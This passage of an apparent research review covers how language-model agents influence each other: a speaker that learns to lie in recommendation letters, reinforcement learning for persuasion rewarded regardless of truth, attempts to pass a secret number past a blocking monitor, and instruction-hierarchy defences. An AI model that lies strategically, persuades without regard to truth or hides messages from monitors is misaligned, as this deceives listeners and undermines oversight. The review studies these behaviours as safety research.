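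The models' safety training also affected the outcome. With a safety-trained model, the speaker's honesty about strong students rose, fell and rose again during the search, ending at 100%. With a version of Llama without safety training, honesty settled at a steady level that was sometimes lower. Li and colleagues had added a step that pushed the speaker to obscure the truth, because safety-trained models tended not to do so, but leaving this step out changed the results little.

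In a longer version, the employer remembered earlier letters. The professor was mostly honest at first, then found that it gained by lying. When it lied too much, the employer retaliated, and the professor settled at a fairly low rate of lying. Li and colleagues, too, compare this to bargaining.

### What reinforcement learning adds

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) did change the speaker's weights. The speaker tries to get a listener to support a claim on a controversial topic. The listener rates the claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the speaker's reward depends only on that rating, not on whether the claim is true. The table shows the average shift in rating when the listener was Llama-3.1-8B.

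| Speaker | Shift after one message | Shift after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after reinforcement learning | 0.03 | 0.38 |

Only the last row involves training for persuasion. That training nearly doubled the small model's shift over three rounds, almost to that of a model more than twice as large. Some of the improvement carried over to listeners the model had not trained against. With one training method, the three-round shift rose from 1.34 to 1.67 for Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

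The choice of listener mattered more than the training. Before training, the small speaker moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points with a single message, almost as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B in three rounds.

Shifts this large are hard to explain if the listener is rational. A rational listener's beliefs average to its prior, so a speaker that always argues for the claim can't raise them on average. If the listener rounds its belief to the nearest of seven evenly spaced positions, rounding could raise its average position by at most one point, but DeepSeek-R1 raised it by more with all three listeners over three rounds. This argument assumes that the listeners' priors were accurate across the claims. However, Cheng and You conclude, from a study in which 45 people reviewed transcripts, that the listener's changes of position were reasonable.

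The shifts measure influence and don't show whether the listener gained or lost. The listener's weights were frozen during training, so it could not learn to resist. The strongest speakers in the table date from early 2025, and newer models may be much more persuasive.

Training may also matter for private codes. In another test by Huang and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4o mini tried to convey a secret number to a second copy while a third blocked any message containing numerical information. The pair had ten rounds of feedback but no training, and failed in all ten runs. The model that rewrote loan applications did learn a private code through reinforcement learning, but only for its own use.

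### Treating other agents' text as data

If a listener treated other agents' messages purely as data, it would learn from an order what the speaker wanted, then decide for itself what to do. The usual way to encourage this is an instruction hierarchy, in which the operator's messages outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text from tools. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that there are only a few message types and that all instructions of the same type have equal authority. If messages from ten agents arrive as the same type, the hierarchy can't rank one agent above another.

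Models don't reliably respect even these few levels. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports tests that changed only how an instruction reached the model, not its text. In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, a policy placed first in the operator's message prevailed less often than the same policy sent first as a labelled user message. This held for all 26 combinations of model and mode, by margins of 6.41% to 48.75%.

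Labels may help if a model learns to use them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends labelling each message between agents, for example as information, a request or a proposal, but its sample code passes the label to the listener as ordinary text. The LLMON method instead trains models on text divided into labelled blocks, where an instruction takes effect only when a separate call names it. The training examples include up to three competing instructions, so the model has to learn which one to carry out.

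Other methods change the model more deeply. *IHDec* (2026) adjusts how a model chooses words as it writes, and ASIDE builds the separation into the architecture.

Completely separating instructions from data may be impossible in current designs, according to *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026). The paper measures how differently Llama 3.1 8B represents instructions and user text at each layer. The difference rises from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then shrinks steadily towards the output. The decline suggests that separation is incomplete but doesn't prove it, because a model could use the distinction in its middle layers to determine its response and no longer need it near the output.

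Separation also has a drawback, since a follower that treated its leader's directives as data would have to decide for itself whether to carry out each one. And separation would protect a listener only from commands. On Huang and colleagues' grid, the listener needed only a list of cells and their values, which is the kind of text it should treat as data, yet the speaker used those values to choose where the listener went.
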